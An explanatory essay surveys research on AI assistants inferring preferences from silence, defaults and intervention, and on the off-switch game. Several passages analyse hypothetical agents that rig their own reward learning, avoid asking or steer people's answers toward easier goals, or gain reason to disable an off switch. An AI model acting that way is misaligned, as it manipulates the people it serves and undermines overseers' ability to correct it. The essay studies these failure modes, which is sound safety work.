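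No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share larger than 1 − 1/e in every game unless RP = NP, which most complexity theorists think is false. The problem is hard because there are more goals than signals. If a person has only k distinguishable gestures, the assistant can have at most k different responses, and someone has to choose the k responses that together satisfy the most goals. This is a version of the maximum coverage problem, for which 1 − 1/e is known to be the limit.

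Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee these rates only if the person also follows the prescribed algorithm, which is a demanding requirement in everyday tasks. The goals may change from round to round, but their order must not depend on what the players do. Without this condition the guarantee fails. Suppose there are three drinks and two gestures. With hindsight, the best fixed code gets the drink right at least two thirds of the time, because it can leave out the drink that came up least often. But an adversary who has watched every earlier round can always pick a drink that the players will get right with a probability of at most one half. The players therefore score at least a sixth of a point per round less than the best fixed code on average, however long they practise. Real people aren't adversaries, but the guarantee doesn't cover a person whose goals change in response to the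 help they get.

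## What can be learned from waiting, and from a person's silence?

People often respond to an assistant by doing nothing. They drink what it poured, let it carry on, or leave a setting unchanged. The assistant can also wait and watch. How much it learns in either case depends on what would probably have happened if the person had wanted something else.

### Waiting before pouring

In the kitchen, the assistant starts with a belief of 0.6 that the person wants tea. It could follow any of three simple plans:

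- It serves tea and ignores the response. This is right whenever the person wants tea, which is 60 per cent of the time.
- It serves tea and switches to coffee if the person leaves the cup. This works for tea-wanters who drink and coffee-wanters who refuse: 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.73.
- It waits to see whether the person reaches for the tea tin, then serves tea if they do and coffee if they don't: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.86.

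Serving tea first does worse than waiting because many people who want coffee drink the tea anyway. This happens on 24 per cent of mornings, and the assistant never finds out that they wanted coffee. If it waits, people who want coffee mislead it on only 8 per cent of mornings, by reaching for the tea tin.

Waiting, however, makes the drink late. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and lateness reduces that value by c, whether the assistant waited or had to replace a refused cup. Waiting is then worth 0.86 − c. Serving tea and switching if it is refused is worth 0.73 − 0.19c, because people refuse 19 per cent of the cups. Waiting is best if c is below about 0.16. Between 0.16 and 0.68, the assistant should serve tea and switch if it is refused. Above 0.68, it should serve tea and not replace a refused cup.

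Even when waiting has no penalty, it is useless if nothing the assistant might see would change its plan. If the assistant initially gave tea a probability above 8/9, it would still think tea more likely after watching the person ignore the tin, so it would pour tea either way.

These calculations also assume that the person acts as if they were alone. If someone sits down and waits because they expect the assistant to bring tea, the assistant will wrongly make coffee.

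### When nobody complains

A coffee-wanter drinks the served tea with probability 0.6. To object, they have to notice that the drink is wrong and then do something about it, such as saying so or pushing the cup away. If they notice with probability 0.8 and then object half the time, the chance of an objection is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

which leaves the 0.6 chance of silent acceptance. Now suppose the person is absorbed in a phone call and notices only 20 per cent of the time. They object with probability 0.1 and accept with probability 0.9. A silent cup then raises the assistant's belief in tea from 0.60 to 0.57/0.93, or 0.61, instead of 0.70. The empty cup looks the same in both cases, so the assistant needs to know how closely the person was paying attention.

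Repeated silence can mislead it further. If each morning is independent evidence, ten cups drunk without objection raise its belief that the person wants tea to above 0.99. But "objects half the time" could also mean that half of all people always object when they notice and the other half never do. The half of coffee-wanters who never object would then drink all ten cups, and almost none of the other half would. Tea-wanters drink all ten with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, because they occasionally leave a cup for some other reason. The belief that the person wants tea is then (0.6 × 0.60)/(0.6 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.50), or 0.64.

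| How a coffee-wanter behaves | Belief in tea after one silent cup | After ten |
|---|---|---|
| Notices 80% of the time, then objects half the time | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Notices 20% of the time, then objects half the time | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Notices 80% of the time, but half of people never object | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Notices 20% of the time, but half of people never object | 0.61 | 0.62 |

If half of people never object, silence can at most double the odds that the person wants tea, so the assistant's belief can't rise above 0.75 however many cups it serves. Evidence about the person helps more than further cups. If the assistant knows that this person has complained about drinks before, it can rule out that they never object. Silence after one cup then raises its belief to 0.88, assuming a 0.8 chance that the person notices a wrong drink.

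### Leave to proceed

An assistant could also announce its plan and give the person a chance to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would choose to do this. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

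A rational person who knows U lets the robot act only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. Without the person's decision, the robot can get only the better of acting and switching itself off, so

Gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

If the person always answers correctly, proposing an action is never worse than taking it at once, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Suppose wanted tea is worth 1, unwanted tea −1 and no drink 0, and the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person wants tea. Pouring at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Proposing tea is worth 0.6, because the person stops only the unwanted cups, so the gain is 0.4.

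The person's permission to proceed is informative because it depends on U. If lightning, rather than a person, might trigger the off switch, the robot would learn nothing about U from surviving the storm, and waiting for the storm to pass could never beat the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot would reason this way if its designers modelled the person as a random part of the environment.

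An assistant gains less by asking as it becomes more certain. If it is 97 per cent sure that the person wants tea, it gains only 0.03 by asking, even if it became that sure by counting its own pouring as evidence. Mistaking its own actions for evidence can therefore remove its reason to let someone correct it.

The gain also shrinks if the person makes mistakes. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 0.6 − e, which beats pouring at once only while e is below 0.4. The assistant that is 97 per cent sure should stop asking once e exceeds 0.03. In this example, asking is worthwhile as long as the person is wrong less often than the assistant would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler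 an off switch.

For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

Gain from deferring = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how steeply this probability rises with U. A correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss that corrections would cause if they were random. Deferring is worthwhile only if the first term exceeds the second, which requires the person's decisions to follow U closely enough and the robot to be uncertain enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

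If the assistant treats silence as permission, the gain can almost disappear. Suppose it announces that it is about to pour tea and goes ahead unless the person objects, and suppose the person objects as often as in the cup example. If the chance of noticing is 0.8, this is worth 0.57 − 0.24 = 0.33, a gain of 0.13 over pouring without a word. If the chance is 0.2, it is worth 0.57 − 0.36 = 0.21, a gain of only 0.01, because the veto the assistant offers would hardly ever work.

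Designers can't fix this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model is limited because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about U another way might have reason to disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

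### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two versions the code it has obtained was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

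| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, and the average payoff is (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible. A perfectly rational person would therefore sometimes be better off with an assistant that acts without asking them.

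Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the person doesn't. It never needs to defer if the person knows nothing relevant that it doesn't. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In the file example, a person who couldn't see the version number would do best to approve every request, for an average payoff of 1/2. The assistant couldn't do better by acting alone, so it would lose nothing by always asking. Once the person can see the number, they refuse everything on version 1.0, including older code that would have worked, so the assistant has a reason not to ask about that code.

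In this game, a "yes" means that the computer runs version 2.0, not that the person has checked and approved the code. If the assistant could report which code it had, the person could make every decision correctly, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication, like limited information, can make the assistant defer less.

### Trainers who give no feedback

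Researchers have also measured what silence means in practice. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase away rats that appeared from different sides of a screen. After each move, a trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Their model has three parameters. The trainer misjudges a move with probability ε, stays silent about a move they think is right with probability μ₊, and stays silent about one they think is wrong with probability μ₋. So

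P(silence | right move) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | wrong move) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose a trainer misjudges one move in ten, usually rewards moves they think are good (silence rate μ₊ = 0.1) and usually ignores moves they think are bad (μ₋ = 0.9). Silence then follows 18 per cent of right moves and 82 per cent of wrong ones, so it is evidence against a move by about 4.6 to 1. If the trainer instead usually punishes bad moves and ignores good ones, with the two rates swapped, silence is evidence for the move by the same ratio. If the two rates are equal, silence gives no evidence about the move.

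Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded to right moves, and to wrong ones, more than half the time.

| What the trainer usually responded to | Sessions | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right moves only | 125 | The move was wrong |
| Both | 93 | Little, if the rates are similar |
| Wrong moves only | 6 | The move was right |
| Neither | 3 | Little, if the rates are similar |

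They had recruited some of these volunteers from dog-training groups, where trainers often use only rewards. In three further studies with paid online workers, trainers responded to both kinds of move in 446 of 519 sessions. But trainers whose silence meant approval were rare in both samples, accounting for 10 of 746 sessions. These results don't carry over directly to a kitchen, where people haven't agreed to teach and may complain about bad drinks without praising good ones. They still show that a designer can't assume silence means approval without knowing the person's habits.

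A program can learn these habits. Once explicit feedback has shown which move is right for some of the rat's positions, the program can check whether the trainer is usually silent after right moves or wrong ones, and interpret other silences accordingly. In a study that 26 people completed, a program that did this learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps than one that ignored silence (p = 0.01). The difference was not significant at the earlier stages, when the program had received too little feedback to work out the trainer's habits.

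Trainers' habits can also change. In one of the volunteer studies, trainers in 6.9 per cent of sessions began by mostly rewarding good moves and later started punishing bad ones as well. Silence would have been much weaker evidence of a wrong move by the end of such a session than at the start.

### Supervisors who don't step in

Someone who supervises a robot and can take over the controls is silent most of the time. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, in *Learning from Interventions*, treat this silence as a sign that the robot is doing well enough. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, gives each action a cost and a threshold B, and sorts the recorded driving into three groups:

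- Actions well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost should be below B.
- Actions just before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above B.
- The expert's own actions should cost less than the alternatives in the same situation.

"Good enough" is a weaker conclusion than "what the expert would have done", because a supervisor who would have driven differently may still see no reason to interfere.

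They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn to take a sharp corner without hitting anything. They counted the 15 steps before each expert takeover as bad. The car became reliable after 1,120 steps, 311 of them under the expert's control. A rival method that learned only from the takeovers needed 560 steps, 223 of them the expert's, so learning from silence didn't speed up learning on the real car, although it did in simulation. It did make the driving smoother. The rival had learned mainly from emergency recoveries and weaved down the track, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217. The car that also learned from silence scored 0.0135, close to the human's 0.0114.

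In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the expert stepped in. An expert who took over at every small fault put in a lot of effort, while one who rarely took over left the learner with almost nothing to learn from.

A supervisor may stay silent for reasons that have little to do with how good the robot's action is. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, include two of them in their model. Stepping in takes effort, and people have to decide before they see what the robot will do, so they rely on what they expect it to do:

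P(person steps in) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Here c is the effort of stepping in, and Φ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Suppose the person's action is better by 1 than the one they expect from the robot. If stepping in takes no effort, they step in with probability 0.84. If c is 2, the probability falls to 0.16, even though the action they expect from the robot is just as bad.

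Korkmaz and Bıyık train two networks together, one to predict what the person would do and one to predict what the person expects the robot to do. A real robot arm learned to fit an eight-sided block through a hole, reaching 80 per cent success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each, while rival methods barely improved. In a study with 10 people, who intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. But it assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do, and it uses information only from the current moment.

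That second simplification matters, according to *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026). The study recorded 8 people supervising a simulated robot in 24 runs and used a separately trained reference program to rate every action. The robot's actions were about as good when people took over as when they didn't. Takeovers instead tended to follow a stretch in which the robot had made no progress. People seem to wait to see whether the robot will recover, so an agent can't treat their silence as approval of each action.

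Teegavarapu and colleagues then built a simulated supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. It ranked six learning methods in the same order as trials with real people did, while simulated supervisors that reacted to single bad actions matched the human trials less closely. This evidence is limited, because the comparison covered only six methods and the researchers had tuned the simulated supervisor on human data. Still, the result is a reason for caution about tests with simulated people. A method can look good in such tests because the simulation shares its assumptions about silence.

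Even a correct interpretation of silence may not reveal the person's goal. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. A program that learned only to avoid being stopped never went near the ground. Similarly, an assistant in the kitchen that learned only to avoid refusals could succeed by serving nothing.

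The problem depends on how much the supervisor lets pass. Only one policy avoids interruption if the supervisor stops every action except the best one, but a huge range of policies do if the supervisor stops only a single bad action, and the program can't tell them apart from the supervisor's silence. Pronovost and colleagues therefore have the program avoid interventions while staying close to an earlier policy that captures something about the task. The spacecraft learned to land with this method.

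The improvement comes from what the earlier policy had already learned. When Pronovost and colleagues started from a policy that had learned only from interventions, their method hardly changed its success rate of nearly 50 per cent. Their experiments show what a supervisor's silence can leave undetermined, but all the supervisors were programs, so the experiments don't show how much remains undetermined with human supervisors.

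### What a room reveals

A person's past behaviour can leave evidence even if nobody was watching. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) consider a robot that arrives in a room where its owner, Alice, has been living for a while. Alice asks it to go to a door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is intact, and it probably wouldn't be if Alice didn't care about it.

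Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a one in ten chance of breaking it each day. It would survive 30 days with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, so finding it intact is strong evidence that Alice has been careful. If the vase stands in a corner where a careless person would have only a one in a thousand chance of breaking it each day, it would survive with probability 0.97, so finding it intact is almost no evidence of care.

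The method compares possible reward functions by how well each explains the current state s₀:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past behaviour | θ)

The sum covers every course of events that could have ended in s₀, with Alice's behaviour modelled as noisily rational. The program searches for the θ that makes s₀ most probable and adds this inferred reward to the instructions it was given.

Shah and colleagues compared the new method with methods that penalise the robot for changing things. All of them spared the vase, but the penalties caused other problems. In a room with a toy train running on a track, one method had the robot break the train immediately to keep its position from changing. When the train needed a new battery and the instructions didn't mention it, the penalty methods let the train run down. The new method inferred from a missing battery and a running train that Alice wanted the train kept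 going. With this method, the robot also picked apples without any instructions after finding two in a basket.

The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The vase would have been intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that she did, and broke it. The method also requires a model of how the world works and a rough estimate of how long Alice has been there. If the robot assumed she had been there for 100 steps, it could explain the train's fresh battery only by supposing that she had waited until the 98th step to put it in, and hardly any goal would lead her to do that.

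This reasoning helps explain why doing nothing is often a safe default. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) write in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes will make things worse, though they add that this is often but not always true. A messy room may show only that its owner had no time to tidy, and a robot that inferred its goals from the room would have no reason to clean it.

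The evidence must also predate the robot's own work. If the robot moves the tea next to the kettle and later takes the tea's position as a sign that the person likes tea, it is again counting its own action as evidence.

### Defaults

A situation can also persist because nobody got round to changing it. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) shows this in pension saving at a large American company. Employees had previously had to sign up for the plan, but the company began enrolling new staff automatically, at 3 per cent of pay, unless they opted out. Enrolment was 86 per cent among these new employees, compared with 49 per cent among those who had joined the year before. Many of the new employees also kept the automatic contribution rate and investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had chosen.

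Staying in the plan was therefore weak evidence of wanting to be in it, and staying out was weak evidence of the opposite. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck, in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2020), infer preferences from the people who would choose the same thing under either default. In Madrian and Shea's figures, 49 per cent enrolled when they had to opt in, and 14 per cent opted out when enrolment was automatic. The other 37 per cent went along with whichever default the company set. Of the 63 per cent whose choice didn't depend on the default, 78 per cent (49/63) wanted to enrol.

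This calculation assumes that the two groups of employees are alike apart from the default, that the default does not change which option is better for anyone, and that nobody rejects an option just because it is the default. It also assumes that people who choose the same way under both defaults are choosing what they want. Even if all this holds, the 78 per cent describes only those people. Applying it to everyone requires a further assumption about the other 37 per cent, whose wishes cannot be inferred from their behaviour. Without it, the share of all employees who want to enrol could be anywhere from 49 to 86 per cent.

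An assistant that serves many people could use the same method by randomly choosing whether to pour each person tea or coffee. Suppose 60 per cent want tea, and people refuse the right drink 5 per cent of the time and the wrong one 40 per cent of the time. Then 19 per cent of those given tea and 26 per cent of those given coffee will refuse their drink. Dividing the coffee refusal rate by the sum of the two rates gives an estimate that 26/45, or 58 per cent, want tea, which is close to the true share.

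But if people who want tea are more polite and refuse unwanted coffee only 10 per cent of the time, refusals of coffee fall to 8 per cent and the estimate drops to 8/27, or 30 per cent. The assistant would conclude that most people want coffee, because those who want tea are less likely to complain.

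## When does asking turn into steering the answer?

An assistant that only waits learns only from what people happen to do. An assistant can learn faster by doing something that people with different goals or habits would react to differently. Drivers do this when they edge towards the next lane to see whether the car beside them will make room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) gave a self-driving car the same ability in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*.

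### A car that tests other drivers

The car has to work out whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. It has a model of each kind of driver, and the distracted one gives less weight to avoiding collisions. The car predicts how both would react to a manoeuvre, and picks the manoeuvre with the highest expected value of

uncertainty before − uncertainty after + λ × driving reward

The uncertainty is the entropy of the car's belief, which is zero when the car is certain and largest when both possibilities are equally likely. The driving reward covers ordinary aims such as avoiding collisions, and λ sets their weight.

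The same calculation works for the kitchen assistant. It assigns tea a probability of 0.6, so its belief has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Waiting to see whether the person reaches for the tea tin removes 0.39 bits on average, while serving tea and watching whether they drink it removes only 0.14. An assistant that chose actions only to gain information would therefore wait. Becoming certain of coffee would remove as much entropy as becoming certain of tea, so the assistant would have no reason to favour either answer.

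Eight people drove in a simulator, sometimes watching the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. In some drives, another car probed their attention by nudging into their lane, braking in front of them or creeping into an intersection. In others, it only watched. Across all drives, it gave "attentive" an average probability of 0.66 when drivers were paying attention and 0.34 when they weren't. Its estimates for both attentive and distracted drivers were significantly more accurate when it probed than when it only watched. It also backed off from distracted drivers, for example by returning to its own lane.

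In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025), Ji, Pan and colleagues extended the idea to a robot that moves through a crowd and estimates people's personalities from how they walk around it. In simulation, probing people instead of just watching them cut the prediction error by 29.2 per cent and the robot's uncertainty by 79.9 per cent. The researchers had to make the robot less aggressive to keep people comfortable.

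Sadigh and colleagues assume that the driver's state doesn't change. They acknowledge that a defensive driver might become more aggressive when a car keeps nudging them, and they didn't test whether people would accept such treatment. The problem grows when a car can also talk. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that a vehicle helps shape the behaviour it observes when it explains its manoeuvres and prepares the driver to take over, so earlier findings about drivers' attention may not apply to it.

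### When one answer is more convenient

Unlike the car, an assistant that is learning its own goal has a motive to steer the answer, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates this with an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people. The agent gives each goal a probability of one half. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 under the matching goal. It can also ask first, and will then adopt whichever goal the answer names.

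Suppose the agent judges every outcome by its current, evenly split values. If it asks, it expects to either bake one cake, worth 0.5, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. The obvious correction is to judge each outcome by the goal the agent will hold when that outcome occurs. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, which is more than the 1.5 from not asking, so the agent asks.

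The correction fails once the agent can predict the answer. If it knows it will hear "cake", asking is worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5. Only an actual answer changes its values, so it deliberately avoids asking. If cakes had been easier to make than deaths, it would have made an effort to ask. Armstrong also lists subtler ways to steer the answer, such as choosing whom to ask, asking when people are tired, or using leading questions. A reply in the discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* attributes the problem to the agent's update rule, which follows the human's answer even though the agent can influence that answer.

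A kitchen assistant could have the same fault by accident. Suppose its designer replaces Bayes' rule with a simpler rule. If the person finishes the cup, the assistant concludes that they want that drink, and if they leave it, that they want the other one. As before, 95 per cent of people finish a drink they want and 60 per cent finish one they don't.

| What the assistant serves first | How often the simple rule concludes "tea" | Average belief in tea under Bayes' rule |
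|---|---|---|
| Tea | 81% | 0.60 |
| Coffee | 26% | 0.60 |

If tea is less work and the assistant is scored on serving whatever it has concluded the person wants, its best strategy is to serve tea first. It is then choosing the conclusion itself, although its records would show only that it offered a drink and respected the response.

### A child asks about a career

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define this distinction in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. In their main example, a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent and treats the answer as final. The banker's goal is easier to achieve, so it yields a reward of 10, while the doctor's yields 1.

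The child's rule is always to adopt whatever the parent says. Whether following this rule counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents beforehand.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
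| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

To define these terms, let h be the complete record of what the agent did and observed, and let μ be the environment, which here means the answer each parent would give. A learning process assigns a probability P(θ | h) to each goal at the end of the record. It is uninfluenceable if there is some fixed rule P(θ | μ), linking facts about the world to goals, such that

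P(θ | h) = Σ P(θ | μ) × P(μ | h)

The sum runs over the possible environments. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about μ, but the goal depends only on μ.

Unriggability is a weaker condition. It concerns the average of the candidate reward functions at the end of each record, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if the expected value of this average is the same whatever policy the agent follows from any point onwards, and riggable if the agent can shift it. The self-deluded assistant outside the closed door had a riggable process, because it could have raised its belief that the human wanted tea by deciding to pour tea. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because beliefs about μ that follow Bayes' rule have the same expected value whatever the agent does.

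In the child's first case, asking either parent reveals which of two worlds the child lives in. No fixed rule that assigns a career to each world can produce the second case, though it looks just as innocent. Consider the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain about banking while this world is still possible, so the rule would have to assign banking to it. A child who hears "doctor" from the father becomes certain about medicine while this world is still possible, so the rule would also have to assign medicine to it. But the rule can assign only one career to each world. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer.

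### Why a stable average isn't enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show how badly an unriggable process can go wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent may reverse the goal, so that it wants its opponent to win, without changing which side it will play. Whether or not it does so, the probability that it will want white to win is one half. The process is therefore unriggable, yet the agent should reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

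Reversing the goal leaves the average unchanged because the coin's two outcomes swap goals. If the coin lands heads, the probability that the agent ends up wanting white to win is 1 if it left the goal alone and 0 if it reversed it. Armstrong had proposed a stricter test in 2015 that catches this, requiring the expected probability of each goal to stay the same both overall and given any particular fact. He illustrated the need for it with a version of the cake-or-death agent that can make three of one and only one of the other, but doesn't know which is which. If someone is about to say that the right goal is the harder one, listening lowers the agent's expected score from 1.5 to 1, although cake and death remain equally likely to be right.

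Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward functions, and therefore the same best behaviour, if the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the true goal in the constructed process may be one that neither parent would recognise. In the child's second case, if both parents favour banking, that goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The child still acts exactly like someone discovering a fact about the world.

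### Losing under every goal

An agent with an unriggable learning process avoids one kind of failure if it maximises value under the goal it will have learned. It never sacrifices reward with certainty, which means choosing a policy when another is sure to do better under every goal the process could return.

A riggable process can lead an agent to give up reward under each goal it might learn, in order to learn the more rewarding one. In the earlier example, the child's mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Suppose that asking the mother now reduces the child's reward by 1 under either goal. Asking her still leads to a banker's reward of 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to a doctor's reward of 1, so the child asks the mother. Without that penalty, the child would have received 10 instead of 9 as a banker, or 1 instead of 0 as a doctor.

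Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would lead the agent to sacrifice reward in this way. A relabelling keeps the process the same but changes the reward functions it returns, for example by swapping two of them or making one larger. So a riggable process may work well when tested with the goals a designer has in mind, but there is always another set of goals that would make it fail.

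Agents then learned by trial and error on a small grid. Money is one step north of the agent's starting position, a stethoscope is one step south, the father is one step west, and the mother is two steps east. Reaching the money gives a banker a reward of 10, reaching the stethoscope gives a doctor a reward of 1, and every step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it reaches, and remains evenly split between the two goals if it asks neither.

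For comparison, a second agent takes its goal to be whatever the mother would say if it went to her, whether or not it goes. The researchers treat her answer as correct.

| What the agent believes the parents will say | What the standard agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
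| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody, takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father, obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother for an answer it already knows, because its rule requires an actual answer. Going straight to the money would have been better whether the goal was banker or doctor. In the second row, the agent could predict that either parent would say "doctor", but an answer would leave it with the less rewarding goal. So it doesn't ask, and it counts the money at half its value, which gives 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the mother's standard, however, it has earned nothing and wasted a step.

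The third row shows the unriggable case, in which the agent asks the father because he is closer. If the parents agree, it earns 5.2 on average, but if they disagree it pursues the wrong goal and loses 0.3, so its true average is 2.45. By its own scoring, it does slightly better than the second agent, which walks further to reach the mother. This failure can't show up in an agent's own score, because the process that chose the goal also does the scoring.

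### Learning what the answer would have been

The second agent uses a remedy that works for any learning process, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent that must maximise whatever goal someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that goal. If it must instead maximise whatever goal the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the goal itself. The remedy is to have it maximise the goal the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but what it writes is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

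In general, the designer picks a default policy, a reference course of action such as doing nothing or going straight to the mother. The goal is then whatever the original process would have returned if the agent had followed that policy:

P(θ | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(θ | h)

Here the sum covers the records the default could have produced. The right-hand side doesn't contain the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable by construction.

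The difficulty then becomes choosing the default. On the grid, the mother's answer was correct only because the default was to visit her. If the default had been to visit the father, the first row's agent should have picked up the stethoscope. The experiments therefore show how an agent can depart from a chosen standard, but they can't show that the standard is right.

A natural default for the kitchen assistant is to do nothing. Its goal is then to serve tea if the person would have reached for the tea tin when left alone, and coffee otherwise. The assistant can't change what the person would have done by pouring a drink. But even if it knew exactly what the person would have done, it would serve the right drink only 86 per cent of the time, the same as when it waited and watched. An assistant that has always poured first would also have to estimate what the person does when left alone,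 which it has never seen.

The designer must also describe the counterfactual precisely. Armstrong and colleagues point out that if the process is "asking a parent", someone has to define both "asking" and "parent" in terms the agent can apply. A fixed goal can still be harmful. If the assistant's goal is always to have as many cups finished as possible, nothing it does will change that goal, but it has a strong incentive to hide the alternatives.

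The most serious cost is that people lose the power to change their minds about the process. Armstrong and colleagues write that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence the modification. A designer who wants complete protection therefore has to settle the important details in advance, when they know least about how the agent will behave. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable and easier to revise. (Decoupled approval, a method for training systems on people's judgements, pursues a similar aim by asking about an action other than the one the system takes.)

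### Would a Bayesian agent manipulate anyone?

Four years earlier, in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, Armstrong (2016) had argued that assistance games face the same danger, because an assistant that can predict and manipulate people will push them to confirm whichever goal is easiest to achieve. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments and doubted that anyone had built or would build such an assistant.

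Christiano argues that an assistant using the usual Bayesian approach has nothing to gain from extracting a convenient answer. In this approach, the person's preferences are fixed before the assistant's first action, and what the person says or does depends on them. The assistant may change what the person says, but it can't change those preferences or expect its belief about them to move in any particular direction.

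Christiano thought the assistant would have no motive to steer people's answers even if the designer's model of people was badly wrong. Suppose the designer assumes that anyone who says they like death really does, and the assistant can make people say so. If the assistant recognises that its own actions produced the words, it won't treat them as evidence. If it doesn't recognise this, it won't expect its actions to produce the words, so it has no reason to take those actions. Christiano could find only two ways for designers to create a motive, and expected them to use neither. They could specify directly how the assistant should update on people's statements, or make the preferences themselves depend on the assistant's actions.

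Armstrong replied with an example in which an assistant points a gun at someone and tells them to say they are perfectly happy. A sensible model implies that they are lying, but one that assumes people are always rational may imply that they enjoy being threatened in this way. According to that second model, nobody's preferences have changed, but the assistant behaves much as it would if it were extracting a confession.

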